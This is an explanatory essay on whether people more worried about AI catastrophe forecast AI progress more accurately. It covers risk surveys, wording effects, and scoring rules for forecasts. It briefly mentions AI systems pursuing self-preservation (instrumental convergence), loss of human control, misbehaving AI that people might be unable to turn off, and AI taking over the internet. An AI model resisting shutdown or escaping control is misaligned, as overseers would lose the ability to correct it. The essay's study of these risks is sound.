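# AI Risk Concern and the Accuracy of Earlier Predictions of AI Progress

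## The question and what it means to be worried about AI risk

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. Some put the probability close to zero and others put it above one half. Nobody can yet check who is right, because the catastrophe, if it comes, may be decades away. Predictions about the abilities of AI systems are easier to check, because forecasters have made dated ones for years and many of the dates have passed. People who want to know whose warnings to believe have therefore asked whether those who worry more about AI also predicted its progress more accurately.

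In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 10%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) reported both statements but rejected the conclusion. He feared people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he feared AI itself. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) noted rising public interest in "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe.

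Such estimates are hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could hold all three views without contradiction, for instance by thinking that regulation is as likely as not, even though Williams sounds far more worried than Hubinger.

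### Forecasts and the people who make them

A capability forecast is a dated prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict the year in which an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's account of the tournament's early results. A question's resolution is the decision on how it turned out, made under rules that the organisers set in advance. Many capability questions concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score AI systems. XPT participants also predicted the scores that language models would reach on one benchmark, MATH, a collection of competition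 mathematics problems.

The forecasters come from several groups. In the largest surveys, "AI researchers" are people who have published at leading AI conferences or journals, whatever their specialty. Safety researchers are the small minority who work on preventing the dangers of AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the XPT's organisers recruited domain experts and superforecasters. The domain experts had knowledge of a subject such as AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. The superforecasters had a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions, and often had no special knowledge of AI.

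Company leaders are another group, and an awkward one because they build the technology that some of them fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The document argues for an international halt, so its selection of quotations leans towards alarm. The general public usually serves as a baseline.

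These groups also differ in how fast they expect AI to advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported the first findings of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts. The median expert expected much slower progress than leaders of the top AI companies did, but much faster progress than the public did.

Researchers usually summarise the link between concern and accuracy with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1. A coefficient of +1 means that accuracy rises with concern along a straight line, −1 means that it falls along a straight line as concern rises, and 0 means that the two have no straight-line relationship. The square of the coefficient gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of it. In the XPT, the most direct test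 so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found coefficients close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, though the scored questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI.

### How researchers measure concern

AI risk concern is how likely or serious a person thinks an AI-caused catastrophe is. The most common measure is the probability they give to human extinction by a fixed date. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave a median of 3%.

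Other researchers ask about a less extreme event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. The choice of event affects how far apart two groups appear. Across all causes, XPT's median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and its median superforecaster 9%, a ratio of about two. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%, a ratio of six.

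The research group AI Impacts took a different approach in two surveys, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

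People can say how worried they are without giving probabilities. Grace and colleagues had respondents rate eleven scenarios from "no concern" to "extreme concern". The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme". The researchers noted a weakness in the scale, which is that respondents could give a high rating because they think a scenario is likely, because they think it would be terrible, or both. The scale also picks up worries that have little to do with catastrophe, since a person can be extremely concerned about deepfakes and still think extinction absurd.

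Behaviour can also indicate whether someone is worried, and observers cite career choice most. People who give up a well-paid job over a danger presumably believe in it, but staying doesn't show a lack of worry. Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger works there, and both express grave worry. An employee who thinks the risk is high may decide that they can best reduce it from inside the company. Views on policy are also hard to interpret. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but some of them may have had jobs or misinformation in mind.

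### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys make it unusually easy to see how wording affects answers, because the researchers randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that each respondent who finished also answered the five-outcome question. The table gives the 2023 results as Grace and colleagues report them.

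| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming human-level AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

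Loss of control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than AI-caused extinction in general. Respondents nevertheless gave it slightly higher numbers. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough that chance may explain part of it, but it doubled the median from 5% to 10%, because people tend to answer such questions in round figures and the shift crossed the halfway mark.

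The first row is odder because its question drew the lowest share of high answers, with a mean of 9% against 16.2% for the general extinction question. An "extremely bad" outcome ought to include extinction, and assuming that human-level AI exists ought to raise the probability further. A likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which leaves less for the extreme ones.

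Grace and colleagues consider the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for their main purpose, since the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of something like extinction under every wording. AI Impacts found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure was not produced by a worried minority of volunteers. Ranking individuals by concern is harder, because the choice of question can change a person's number by as much as the difference between neighbours in the ranking.

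Less careful comparisons can be much more misleading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. However, the audience had chosen to attend, their question included an added remark about "unimpeded" development, and they picked a range, whereas the researchers typed a number. The surveys were also separated by more than two years of AI progress. No one knows how much each of these differences contributed to the gap. Grace and colleagues report that in the XPT's companion survey of the public, college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the organisers asked, with far lower answers from those who saw examples of the odds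 of rare events.

### Timelines, benchmarks and pessimism

Concern about AI risk is different from having a short timeline, though people often treat them as the same. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will match or exceed humans at nearly all tasks. Someone who expects such machines by 2030 but thinks they will be easy to control may worry less than someone who expects them in 2090 and thinks they will be lethal. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Yet by one measure researchers became somewhat less worried, as the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

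Short timelines and concern about AI risk are somewhat related, however. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about eleven years earlier than the rest, and their median estimate for extinction was 10%, against 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. Whether a timeline counts as short also depends on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all tasks, the 50% date was 2047, but when they asked about all occupations, it was 2116.

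Expecting fast benchmark gains is an even narrower belief. A benchmark tests a particular skill, and a forecaster can predict a near-perfect score next year while doubting that the score means much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 wave of LEAP, separates its questions on human-level AI from one on near-term progress on a benchmark for the length of tasks that AI can complete. People can also worry about AI risk while doubting current methods. In Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, about 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning approaches can produce artificial general intelligence.

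General pessimism is the remaining source of confusion. A person who expects disaster from pandemics, war and climate change will probably give a high probability of disaster from AI too, and that estimate reflects temperament more than any view of AI. The XPT's domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to catastrophe from all causes together, so part of their extra worry about AI may come from general pessimism. Analysts can check this with LEAP's paired questions on deaths from any source and deaths from AI. But many worried researchers are not pessimistic. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

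Well-known people hold all four combinations of high or low worry and fast or slow expected progress. Amodei, whose 10–25% estimate places him among the worried, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, as Franzen reported. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". But in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave a timeline of about eighty years and called it more conservative than the typical researcher's. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil repeated his old prediction of human-level AI by 2029 and was cautiously optimistic about the dangers. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero, according to Field.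 He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

| | Expects fast progress | Expects slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | Dario Amodei: 10–25% chance of civilisational catastrophe (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*); internet takeover possible within a year (Franzen) | Stuart Russell: machines may pursue what people ask for and not what they want (Grace and colleagues); about eighty years to human-level AI (*Human Compatible*) |
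| Not very worried | Ray Kurzweil: cautious optimism; human-level AI by 2029 (both from *The Singularity Is Nearer*) | Yann LeCun: risk effectively zero (Field); at least a decade to human-level AI (2024 Fridman interview) |

Each placement in the table reflects a person's view on the date of the statement, and that view may have changed since. Public debate is mostly between people in the top left, such as Amodei, and people in the bottom right, such as LeCun. If AI advances quickly, Amodei's side will look wiser than LeCun's, but Kurzweil will also look wise, and Russell will not. A fair test of whether worry is associated with accurate predictions has to compare people who expected a similar pace of progress.

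### Why concern must come first in time

Researchers also need to record concern before the outcomes are known, because the outcomes can change it. Suppose that in 2022 there are 100 forecasters, half of them worried about AI and half not, with 25 accurate forecasters in each half, so concern and accuracy are unrelated. AI then advances faster than many expected, and 15 of the unworried forecasters who were wrong become worried. An analyst who measures concern only in 2026 finds 65 worried people, of whom 38% were accurate, and 35 unworried people, of whom 71% were. Worried people now appear to be worse forecasters, although this was not true when they made their predictions. The opposite error can occur if people who correctly predicted fast progress become worried as it happens.

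It is hard to say how often this happens, because the surveys did not follow the same individuals from year to year. VentureBeat described the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey as surprised and "increasingly concerned" by rapid progress, but the fall in high estimates of extremely bad outcomes suggests the opposite. Later evidence suggests some movement towards caution. In 2023, 35% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. By November 2026, Sandle reported a majority for slowing or stopping frontier development. The comparison is loose because the questions and samples differ, but a shift of that size among people who had watched three years of rapid progress would be enough to invalidate a test that measured their concern only afterwards.

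The XPT avoids the problem because participants gave their risk estimates and short-range forecasts in the same months of 2022, well before the questions resolved. For public figures, the equivalent safeguard is a dated statement, since a later recollection of having always been worried is poor evidence.

### Other differences between the worried and the unworried

Even in a well-timed comparison, people who are more worried about AI risk differ from those who are less worried in other ways too. Field's survey, from around the start of 2025, gives the most detail on these differences. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning,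 and then their agreement with nine statements about risk.

Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves. Respondents more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are generally overstated (a correlation of −0.23) and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (−0.30). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

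These links are modest, and not all of the measures show one. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.09 with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Some of the pattern also comes from the roughly ten safety researchers, who knew the concepts and firmly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated. Their average agreement with that idea was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics.

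Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Causation could just as well run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The same ambiguity applies to a result from Grace and colleagues, whose respondents gave a median extinction estimate of 9% if they had thought a lot about the question and 5% if they had thought little about it. Field's experiment counts somewhat against his explanation. He gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them about the dangers of advanced technology, and found no clear change in opinion. However, a short reading can cover little of a large literature, and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

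The most concerned respondents were, however, a little less familiar with the technical concepts of machine learning, and those who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised statistical tool, were more inclined to think general AI too distant to worry about. The worried and the unworried therefore tend to have read different things and to do different jobs, and either difference could affect how well they predict a benchmark score. Matching them on background would not remove the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk.

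## How to score predictions of AI progress fairly

Most capability forecasts are probabilities or ranges, so they are seldom simply right or wrong. Two forecasters may both have thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad unlikely, but one who gave it a 30% chance did better than one who gave it 1%. Researchers measure such differences with a scoring rule, a formula that penalizes a forecast based on the outcome. The choice of formula and the choice of questions can each change which forecaster scores better.

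### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

Two scoring rules are the most widely used for events that either happen or don't. Let p be the stated probability, and o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Brier score = (p − o)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that happens gets an infinite score. Some papers reverse the scale, so readers have to check before comparing scores across publications. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), for instance, defines the Brier score as 1 − (p − o)², which makes higher better.

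Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. To see why his rule works, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

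q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. The expected log score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero also gives p = q.

Some plausible scoring rules reward people for misstating their beliefs. Suppose organisers penalise people by the distance between their forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance then expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest if they call the event impossible (p = 0). Counting a forecast as correct whenever it falls on the right side of 50% doesn't create this incentive, but, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, it treats 51% and 99% alike.

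Even specialists can misjudge whether a score is proper. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) proposed a "Brier Index" for the Forecasting Research Institute. The index is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage, so perfect foresight earns 100% and always answering 50% earns 50%. The paper first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does. Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim after two readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Rescaling a proper score or adding a constant keeps it proper, but a nonlinear change such as taking a square root may not. The problem was small in practice, since in their example the incentive to exaggerate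 had nearly vanished by ten independent questions.

### A worked example

Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 2% chance and forecaster B gives it 10%. Real forecasters have disagreed about AI by similar amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters in the XPT gave a 7.2% chance to the score that language models later reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while domain experts gave it 25%.

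| | A (2%) | B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.960 | 0.810 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Log score if the event happens | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Log score if it does not | 0.02 | 0.11 |

B scores better if the event happens, and A scores better if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, B has the better expected score if the true chance of the event exceeds 6%, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Under the log score, the threshold is about 5%.

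A single outcome is weak evidence of whether A or B understood the situation. If an observer starts with even odds on whether 2% or 10% is the true chance and the event happens, the odds should move to 5 to 1 in B's favour, because B thought it five times as likely. That shift is noticeable but far from conclusive. If the event doesn't happen, the odds should move to only 1.09 to 1 in A's favour. Ten such events are not enough either. Even if they are independent and each has exactly the 10% chance B gave it, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens, in which case A has the better record under both rules.

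The rules can also rank forecasters differently after hundreds of questions. Suppose A and B each repeat their forecast for 200 events, and 11 of them happen, a rate of 5.5%. A has the better average Brier score (0.0532 to B's 0.0540), but B has the better average log score (0.226 to A's 0.234). More data would not resolve this, because neither forecaster is right and the rules weigh their errors differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen with any two proper rules and advise choosing the rule to suit the purpose.

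The log score distinguishes between small probabilities more sharply than the Brier score, which is useful for unlikely but important events. If the event happened, a third forecaster who had given it 0.1% would receive a Brier score of 0.998, barely worse than A's 0.960, but a log score of 6.91 against A's 3.91. People who care about the difference between a one-in-fifty risk and a one-in-a-thousand risk will prefer the log score, although one confident mistake can then outweigh the rest of a long record. No proper scoring rule is enough for the most extreme outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any forecast of a quantity, there is another with almost the same expected score but quite different behaviour at the extremes.

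### Scoring a numerical forecast

Many capability questions ask for a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of a year. Organisers often ask for a few quantiles. A forecaster's 90th percentile, for example, is the value that they think the answer has a 90% chance of falling below. If x is the forecast for quantile level t and y is the outcome, the quantile score is

t(y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − t)(x − y) if y is below x.

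Suppose a forecaster's 90th percentile for a benchmark score is 70%. If the result is 80%, the penalty is 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the result is 60%, the penalty is 0.1 × 10, or 1. This asymmetry makes the rule proper, because the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by naming a value that they expect the outcome to exceed one time in ten. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, credits proper rules for quantiles to Jose and Winkler. For a median, the penalty is half the distance between forecast and outcome, so that distance is a sound way to score the median of a quantity, even though it is improper for the probability of an event.

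If the forecaster supplies a whole probability distribution, analysts can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to a result at or below x. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where the term in braces equals 1 if the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula takes every possible threshold, asks whether the result will come in under it, and adds up the Brier scores. Consider a forecaster who spreads probability evenly between 40% and 80%, and another who names 60% exactly. If the result is 60%, the cautious forecaster pays 3.3 and the confident one pays nothing. If it is 90%, the cautious forecaster pays 23.3 and the confident one pays 30.

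The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is measured in the units of the question, so averaging it across questions can be misleading. Waghmare and Ziegel describe research showing that the CRPS gives too much weight to widely spread quantities. If company revenue is measured in billions of dollars, an error of $10 billion would count the same as an error of 10 points on a benchmark, though the two aren't comparable.

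A simpler check is to count how often the truth falls inside people's 80% intervals, which should be about 80% of the time if they are well calibrated. Epoch AI, a research group, published such figures for an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The share of valid intervals that contained the answer ranged from 57.7% for the revenue of leading AI companies to 87.0% for a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Each figure covers many people's answers to one question, so a single unexpected result can make most of them miss. The figures also do not measure any individual's calibration.

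Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could achieve 80% coverage on ten benchmarks by giving eight intervals from 0% to 100% and two so narrow that they miss. The interval score prevents this by also penalizing width. For an 80% interval, it equals the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval, so lower scores are better. If the result is 73%, an interval of 50–70% scores 20 + 30 = 50, while an interval of 40–80% scores 40.

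### Comparing people who answered different questions

Raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the extreme example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. Statisticians can split an average score into the forecaster's miscalibration, minus their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, plus the uncertainty of the questions. For the Brier score, that uncertainty equals r(1 − r), where r is the share of events that happen. A forecaster who knows only r and always predicts it scores 0.25 on questions where half the events happen and 0.0475 where 5% do. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster appears about five times more skilled on the second set, but the difference comes entirely from the questions.

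The problem is worse when forecasters can choose their questions. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) studied the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament with over 4,300 forecasters and more than 300 events. Participants chose which events to forecast, and almost two thirds of the possible pairs of person and event had no forecast. People presumably chose events they knew about or thought easy, which makes their average scores overstate their skill. Researchers can avoid this by using only the questions that everybody answered, but a large tournament may have very few of them.

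Bo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from school testing. Their model jointly estimates each forecaster's expertise, each event's difficulty, and how well each event separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Success counts for more on events that separate them well. Expertise estimates from three years of the tournament predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than the earlier Brier scores did. However, the method assumes that all the questions draw on one underlying ability. That is doubtful if a tournament mixes AI benchmarks with elections and wars, because adjusting for difficulty doesn't show that people who forecast one subject well will forecast the others well.

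Simpler adjustments estimate each question's difficulty as a single number and subtract it from forecasters' scores. ForecastBench, the institute's contest between AI systems and human forecasters, includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *The copier line* explains that the tournament ranking measures the difficulty of these questions by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market was confidently wrong, the question counts as hard. Few benchmark questions have a busy market whose price could be used this way. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the human superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024 while newer AI systems face entirely different ones, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment. The objection is correct, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters'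 services and has an interest in the result.

When most people answered most questions, analysts can standardise scores within each question. They subtract the question's average score from a forecaster's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. For example, if a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25 on a question with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the result is −1, one standard deviation better than average. Revenue and benchmark questions then count equally. However, the result depends on who else took part. If everybody badly underestimated a benchmark, the least wrong person gets an excellent standardised score. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences when everybody gave nearly the same answer.

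Scorers also need a rule for skipped questions, and any rule will favour some forecasters. Filling a gap with 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which penalises people for skipping easy questions and rewards them for skipping questions that most people got wrong. Filling it with the group's median forecast gives them credit for a prediction that is often more accurate than those of most group members. It is usually better to leave gaps blank and adjust for difficulty, provided that people did not skip questions for reasons connected with the answers.

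The number of questions matters as much as the method. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that reliable scores for individuals may take 100 or more resolved questions, which few AI tournaments have. With fewer questions, luck has more effect on the scores, which pulls any measured correlation between concern about AI risk and accuracy towards zero. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2, and a small sample could easily fail to detect it.

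### Why scores need baselines

To judge whether forecasters did well, and not just which of them did best, analysts compare them with a baseline, a mechanical forecast that needs no insight. The weakest common baseline spreads probability evenly over the possible range. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, used it to assess a tournament on AI progress that it had commissioned from the forecasting website Metaculus. About 70% of the site's combined predictions beat this baseline, but the margin was much narrower than on Metaculus's numerical questions generally.

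Another baseline is "no change", which is easy to beat in AI because benchmark scores tend to rise. Extending the recent trend is harder to beat. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 40% to 55% over the past year, and a forecaster predicts 60% for next year. If the result is 72%, the forecaster misses by 12 points and beats "no change", which misses by 17. But extending the trend would have given 70%, a miss of only 2. This matters when comparing forecasters by their level of concern, because a worried forecaster may beat a sceptic merely by extending a trend that the sceptic ignored. That is a real advantage, but it requires no special understanding of where AI is going.

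A baseline has to use the information that was available when each person answered. During the AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards. LEAP had a similar problem in its eighth wave, which asked panellists how long a software task AI systems could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours at the start, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on the benchmark's published results three days before the survey closed. The new record was close to the median forecast, so late respondents could have simply copied it.

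The review *Forecasting* warns that a "skill score", the percentage improvement on a naive forecast's Brier score, is not proper. Suppose the naive forecast is 10%. Its Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by that score makes an error when the event doesn't happen count 81 times as much as an equal error when it does. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would get the best expected skill score by saying about 0.3%. Subtracting the naive forecast's score instead avoids this problem, because the forecaster can't change the amount subtracted.

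### The scale of benchmark scores

The same percentage-point gain on a benchmark represents different amounts of progress depending on the starting score. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a system's failures, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes ten elevenths of them. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the number of solved problems but barely shows on a chart. Measuring prediction errors in percentage points therefore makes all forecasters look accurate on benchmarks where scores are near 0% or 100%, so their ranking depends mostly on benchmarks with scores in between.

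One remedy is to convert a score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), before measuring the error. The rise from 50% to 60% is then 0.41 and the rise from 89% to 99% is 2.50. A forecaster who predicts 1% when the result is 3% makes about the same error as one who predicts 50% when the result is 75%. One reason to use this scale comes from item response theory. In its standard model, which Bo and colleagues describe, the log-odds of solving a problem rise linearly with ability. If all the problems on a benchmark were equally hard, steady growth in ability would produce a straight line in log-odds and an S-shaped curve in percentages. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so this holds only roughly.

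Converting scores to log-odds can change how forecast errors compare. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 12.6 points too low for OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, and 7.1 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. In log-odds, the two errors are almost the same size, at 0.57 and 0.55.

But using the log-odds scale requires knowing the highest achievable score, and benchmarks often contain faulty problems that no system can be expected to solve. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified is defective. Nobody knows the exact maximum, but if it is 90%, the error on that benchmark nearly triples, from 0.55 to 1.60. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, since random guessing among four options earns 25%. Other benchmarks are not scored as percentages. On RE-Bench, which sets AI systems research-engineering tasks, a score of 1 matches a human reference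 solution and the theoretical maximum is about 1.82. Some respondents predicted scores above that maximum, probably because they had not noticed it.

Trend baselines also depend on the scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. When Kučinskas and colleagues replaced the Brier score with their index, their projected date for AI systems to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, even though the data were the same. Analysts should therefore choose the scale before the results arrive. They can still convert old forecasts to a new scale if forecasters gave quantiles, since the median of the log-odds is the log-odds of the median. The share of 80% intervals that contain the true value does not depend on the scale, so it is a useful check on the other measures.

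### Which questions to ask

Even a perfect scoring formula measures accuracy only on the questions that organisers chose. Open Philanthropy's analysis found no bias on average in the Metaculus forecasts, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. People who expected rapid progress would therefore have scored better against their opponents if the tournament had included more benchmark questions, and worse if it had included more questions about papers. The analysis covered 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, most of them before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about forecasting today.

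Its author also doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. One asked about the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, many of which run physical simulations and don't train AI. Others were about the number of new papers over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of research. On some language benchmarks, a lower number means a better model, so analysts have to reverse the scale on those questions before judging who was optimistic.

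A test of AI risk concern should distinguish questions about benchmarks from questions about effects on the world. Benchmark questions barely test the view of an unworried forecaster who expects high scores but doubts that they matter outside the laboratory. Questions about revenue, jobs or cyberattacks test that view more directly, but laws, prices and fashion also affect the answers. A fair tournament includes both types, sets the mix before anyone knows the outcomes, and reports the results for each type separately.

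### When the answer is in doubt

Organisers also have to decide what happened, and this is unusually difficult for AI because the tests keep changing. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. The official result was first 66.3% and later 72.6%, and that revision doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

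Sometimes evaluators have not tested every model that might have set the top score. The AI Digest resolved its RE-Bench question at 1.13, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Evaluators had not run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, either of which might have scored higher. The median forecast of 1.1 therefore looks almost perfectly accurate, but it may have been too low. On FrontierMath, the baseline and the final result came from different evaluators. The baseline of about 24% came from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI, whose tests produced the final result, had measured no more than 18.7% for the same model.

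A company can make a question impossible to score by dropping what it asks about. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, the ability of AI to change people's minds, from medium to high. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from its risk framework, so the organisers could not score the question. Questions about OpenAI's other risk categories had a milder version of this problem, since forecasters had to predict both what the models could do and what the company would admit. Cancelled questions are common even in well-run contests. *FutureEval spring results* reports that organisers of one Metaculus tournament annulled 30 of 327 questions. Random cancellations do little harm, but cancellations can distort a comparison if most of the affected questions would have resolved the same way.

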